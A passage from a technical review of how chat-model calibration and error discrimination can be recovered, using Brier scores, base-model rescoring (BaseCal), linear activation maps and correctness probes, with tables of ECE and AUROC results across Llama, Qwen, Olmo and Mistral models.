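When a study doesn't report AUROC, the Brier score can serve as a partial check on discrimination. If a model's confidence always equals its overall accuracy a, its Brier score is a(1 − a), the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition. A calibrated model with a lower score must be able to separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

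GPT-4o passes this check on MedMCQA after DACA, with a score of 0.148. If the model was never underconfident before the correction, its error rate was at least its ECE of 0.212, so a constant confidence would have scored at least 0.212 × 0.788 = 0.167.

With Xie and colleagues' adaptive temperatures, all three models had better Brier scores on MMLU than if they had given every answer a confidence equal to their accuracy, but none did on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, the method cut Llama 2 7B's ECE from 0.507 to 0.197 and its Brier score from 0.480 to 0.264. The model was right 32.2% of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.322 would have produced a better Brier score of 0.218. Part of the 0.264 comes from the remaining calibration error, so the model may still rank its answers better than chance.

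## Recovering confidence from the base model or from internal activations

If the chat model gives a right answer and a wrong one the same probabilities, changing the temperature cannot separate them. The base model's scores for those answers might separate them, as might the chat model's activations, which contain thousands of numbers for every token it writes. Using either source goes beyond rescaling, so it tests the broadest of the three senses of "recoverable".

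### Scoring answers with the base model

Tan and colleagues developed two methods, BaseCal-ReEval and BaseCal-Proj. Both keep the chat model's answer but replace its confidence, and neither needs questions with known answers.

In BaseCal-ReEval, the chat model answers a question, and the base model then reads the same prompt followed by that answer. At each position, the base model assigns a probability to the token the chat model wrote. The average of these probabilities is the new confidence:

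confidence = (1/n) × Σₜ p_base(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the answer, and n is the number of tokens. The drawback is the extra compute needed to pass every answer through a second model.

BaseCal-Proj avoids this by estimating what the base model's activations would have been. A language model computes its logits from its final-layer activations, a list of 4,096 numbers at each position in Llama 3.1 8B. For most of their datasets, Tan and colleagues had the chat model answer 10,000 training questions, then gave the same text to both models and recorded the two lists at every position. They fitted a matrix W and a list of constants b to make

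W × h_chat + b

as close as possible to h_base, measured by squared error. Here h_chat and h_base are the two models' activations. After that, the method no longer runs the base model. It applies W and b to the chat model's activations, feeds the result into the base model's output layer, and averages the probabilities of the tokens the chat model wrote.

### How much calibration error remains

Olmo 2 7B has public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.044 for the base model, 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after DPO, and 0.212 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The linear map reduced the final model's ECE to 0.031.

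Supervised fine-tuning caused about 70% of the total rise in Olmo 2, but in Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of Mistral checkpoints, the harm appeared only after DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by grouping sampled answers by meaning, whereas the measure used for Olmo 2, average token probability, also depends on wording. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore have increased Olmo 2's confidence in its phrasing as well as its facts.

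The results for three chat models show that the methods work much better on some questions than on others:

| Chat model | Questions | ECE, own probabilities | ECE, linear map | ECE, scored by base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.249 | 0.246 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.313 | 0.296 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.139 | 0.112 |
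| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 0.556 | 0.338 | 0.316 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SQuAD | 0.601 | 0.409 | 0.322 |
| Olmo 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Olmo 2 7B | Natural Questions | 0.440 | 0.271 | 0.230 |
| Olmo 2 7B | SQuAD | 0.446 | 0.239 | 0.213 |

The linear map accounts for little of the large errors on Natural Questions and SQuAD, because the base model's own scores have nearly the same errors. SQuAD is especially hard in this test because the prompt left out the articles its questions are about.

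Averaging the token probabilities may cause part of the problem. Suppose the base model gives the first token of a wrong name a probability of 0.40, and the next two tokens, which complete the name, 0.98 and 0.99. The probability of the whole name is 0.39, but the average over its tokens is 0.79. The average can therefore be far too high even if every token probability is well calibrated. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's remaining error on Natural Questions seems to come from the scale of its confidence scores, since fitting a temperature with labels lowered its ECE to 0.046.

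The linear map transfers well between sets of open-ended questions. Fitting it on one set and using it on another changed ECE by only 0.0005 on average, whereas doing the same with a temperature raised ECE by 0.089. But the map only approximates the base model's confidence, including its errors on hard questions.

### What the linear map shows about lost information

BaseCal-ReEval can't show whether a chat model still has information about which answers are right after chat training, because its confidence comes from a base model that never had that training. It would work just as well if chat training had removed that information from the chat model.

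The linear map is better evidence because W, b and the base model's output layer stay the same for every question once the map is fitted. Only the chat model's activations can therefore make the confidence differ from one answer to the next. Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't entirely destroy calibration information.

The chat model's output layer takes the same final-layer activations as input. In Llama 3.1 8B, this layer turns 4,096 numbers into about 128,000 logits, so the full set of logits should preserve nearly everything the map can use. Information is lost when researchers keep only the probability of the chosen token.

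However, a fall in ECE doesn't show that the map recovered any ranking. If W divided every activation by T, b were zero and the two models had the same output layer, the method would be ordinary temperature scaling.

Tan and colleagues don't report AUROC, but their Brier scores partly reflect discrimination. On MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B, DACA's single temperature gave an ECE of 0.047 and a Brier score of 0.180, while the linear map gave 0.034 and 0.150. The difference in calibration is too small to explain much of the difference in Brier score, so the map probably recovered some ranking. The Brier score improved less for Olmo 2, from 0.190 to 0.177, and didn't improve for Qwen2.5.

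On TriviaQA, however, the map did worse than a temperature fitted with labels. Its Brier score for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.185, compared with 0.170 for the temperature, and it was also slightly worse for the other two models. The chat models' own probabilities seem to have ranked their TriviaQA answers about as well as the map did.

### Accuracy above a fixed threshold

Tan and colleagues also tested selective prediction on TriviaQA, accepting only answers with confidence above a threshold that they varied from 0.5 to 0.95. Accuracy was higher with the linear map than with the chat model's own probabilities at every threshold. They take this as evidence that the map is better at identifying reliable answers.

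Like the test of DACA, this one depends on both calibration and ranking. With a fixed threshold, a model that ranks its answers worse can score higher. Suppose a model gives each of 300 right answers a confidence of 0.99 and each of 100 wrong answers 0.96. Its AUROC is 1, but every threshold up to 0.95 accepts all 400 answers, so the accuracy of the accepted answers stays at 75%. The calibrated model with four confidence levels has an AUROC of 0.667, but a threshold of 0.85 accepts only its top group, which is right 90% of the time.

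Comparing accuracy at equal coverage avoids the problem. Li and colleagues use a measure of this kind, the prediction-rejection ratio. They sort the answers by confidence, calculate accuracy among the top one, the top two and so on, and average the results to get A. The ratio is

(A − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

where A_random is the expected value for a random order and A_perfect is the value when every right answer comes first. The model with perfect separation scores 1, and the model with four levels scores 0.42. Neither score would change if someone rescaled the confidences without changing their order. A score like this for the linear map and for the chat model's own probabilities would show whether the map improves the ranking.

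### Probes that predict errors

Unlike the linear map, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's activations) learns from answers labelled right or wrong.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes on the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models wrote free-form answers, and the researchers located the words that stated the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They trained a logistic regression, usually on 10,000 labelled answers, to predict whether the answer was correct from the activations at the last token of those words. The output measure in the table below is the lowest probability among the answer's tokens. WinoBias asks which of two people, identified by their professions, a pronoun refers to.

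| Model | Questions | Output AUROC, base → chat | Probe AUROC, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.85 → 0.74 | 0.84 → 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | Maths | 0.84 → 0.75 | 0.96 → 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | WinoBias | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.89 → 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | Average of ten datasets | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0.83 → 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.82 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | Maths | 0.78 → 0.86 | 0.96 → 0.95 |
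| Llama 3 8B | WinoBias | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | Average of ten datasets | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.84 → 0.86 |

Mistral's results on TriviaQA are the clearest sign that a chat model can retain information internally that its output probabilities lack. The base model's output probabilities ranked its answers as well as the probe did. In the chat model, the output AUROC was 0.11 lower than in the base model, while the probe's AUROC was about the same. Llama 3 shows the same pattern on TriviaQA, but its output AUROC drops by only 0.03.

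The base models are also a necessary control for the chat models' probes. On WinoBias, the probe's AUROC was about 0.3 higher than the output's before chat training, but researchers who studied only the chat models might have attributed that gap to chat training. Averaged over all ten datasets, the output's AUROC barely changed with chat training, and the probe's rose slightly.

These comparisons between base and chat models have the same weakness as other paired AUROCs, because the two versions made different mistakes. Orgad and colleagues also used different prompts for the two versions. Comparing probe and output within one version is more reliable, because both score the same answers.

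### Written confidence and internal signals

Chat models often write nearly the same confidence for every answer, so the gap between probes and written confidence can be larger. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.527 to 0.683 for the confidence scores that small chat models wrote. Only the 3% to 13% of responses with scores below the top of the scale contributed to the ranking.

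*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) reports probe AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 for seven of eight chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The eighth, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, was an outlier. The models' written confidence averaged about 95% to 99%. The study then used each probe's scores as targets for fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. At 7 to 32 billion parameters, the models' written confidence gained between 91% and 115% of the probe's discrimination. At 70 billion, a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap, measured by the probabilities of the possible confidence values.

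This result shows that a chat model can learn to state the confidence that a probe recovers from its activations. Without a base-model control, it doesn't show that chat training had broken an earlier connection between activations and stated confidence. That connection may never have existed, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that base models also state their confidence poorly.

The study argues for a routing failure, in which information about correctness exists but doesn't reach the point where the model writes its confidence. Its main evidence comes from activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Patching at the position of the confidence number produced 91% of the full effect in one direction and 89% in the other, while patching in the middle of the question did no better than chance.

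*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but its evidence about chat models is weaker. Miao and Ungar trained a linear probe on the base model Qwen2.5 7B to predict how often it would answer each question correctly over 50 attempts. The probe explained 55% of the variation in this rate on test questions. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence, and the two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

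Miao and Ungar tested chat models differently, by taking the direction for stated confidence from each base model and adding it to the chat version's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, average stated confidence was 88% without the added direction and ranged from 11% to 96% as they varied the direction's strength. Chat training had therefore preserved a way to control stated confidence. The test doesn't show whether it also preserved the direction that predicts correctness.

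*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don’t Know* (2026) also concludes that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model's awareness of what it doesn't know intact but damages its ability to express that awareness. The paper repairs this damage by resetting selected neurons to their pretrained state. Because this method, like BaseCal-ReEval, uses the base model, a successful repair can't by itself prove that the information survived fine-tuning.

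A probe can also have better calibration than written confidence without containing more information. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the two on 3,020 predictions by a model trained for forecasting. The ECE was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the written confidence, but both had an AUROC of about 0.76. On that test, rescaling the written confidence might have improved calibration as much as reading the activations did. On questions from one news source, however, the AUROC of the written confidence fell to 0.587.

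Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, train a probe to predict the error in the model's probability, y − p, where p is that probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A probe can partly predict this error without using any information beyond p. If a model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 0.95, the average error for those answers is −0.25, and a probe can learn that correction just by detecting high confidence. To show that activations add information, a study has to compare the probe with the best rescaling of p on the same answers.

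### Does the probe only detect hard questions?

Because a probe learns from labels, it may learn only to recognize the kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong. On WinoBias, for example, language models often fail when a sentence goes against a gender stereotype. A probe that detected such sentences could predict many errors, even if the model had no internal sign that its answer was wrong.

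Orgad and colleagues also probed the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. On TriviaQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.76 for Mistral's chat version and 0.77 for Llama 3's, compared with 0.85 and 0.83 at the answer. Most of what the probes predicted was available before the answer began. This early signal can still be useful, because the activations may reflect whether this particular model knows the answer, not just whether the question is hard for everyone.

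One way to tell these apart is to train a second classifier on the text alone. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) did this for errors in reasoning. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 and the text classifier 0.78. With additional controls, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73. Adding the probe's score to the text classifier raised the classifier's AUROC by 0.037, so the activations contained a little information that the text features missed.

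A stricter test compares several attempts at the same problem, which holds difficulty constant. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, defines a within-problem AUROC to do this. For each problem with both right and wrong attempts, it measures how often a right attempt has a higher score than a wrong one, then averages over those problems. A probe that only detected hard problems would have a within-problem AUROC of 0.5.

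In a related test, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question from Mistral's chat version and chose the one with the highest probe score. Accuracy improved on all three tasks. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer or gave many different ones. Those groups exaggerate the benefit, because choosing any less common answer helps when the usual one is wrong. But a probe that responded only to the question would have given all 30 answers the same score, so the overall improvement is good evidence that the activations contain information about individual answers. The base models showed similar gains, which means this gap between activations and output also predates chat training.

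The information is hard to use on unfamiliar tasks. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely beat the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly datasets that called for similar skills, such as recalling facts. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned confidence in *Making LLMs Say What They Know* still had an AUROC of 0.757 on Natural Questions and 0.834 on PopQA, two other sets of factual questions.

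A probe that detects errors in a model's reasoning may still fail to predict whether those errors will make the final answer wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of three chat models. Probes detected the inserted errors with an AUROC of at least 0.98. At the same layers, they predicted which errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.53, which is no better than chance.
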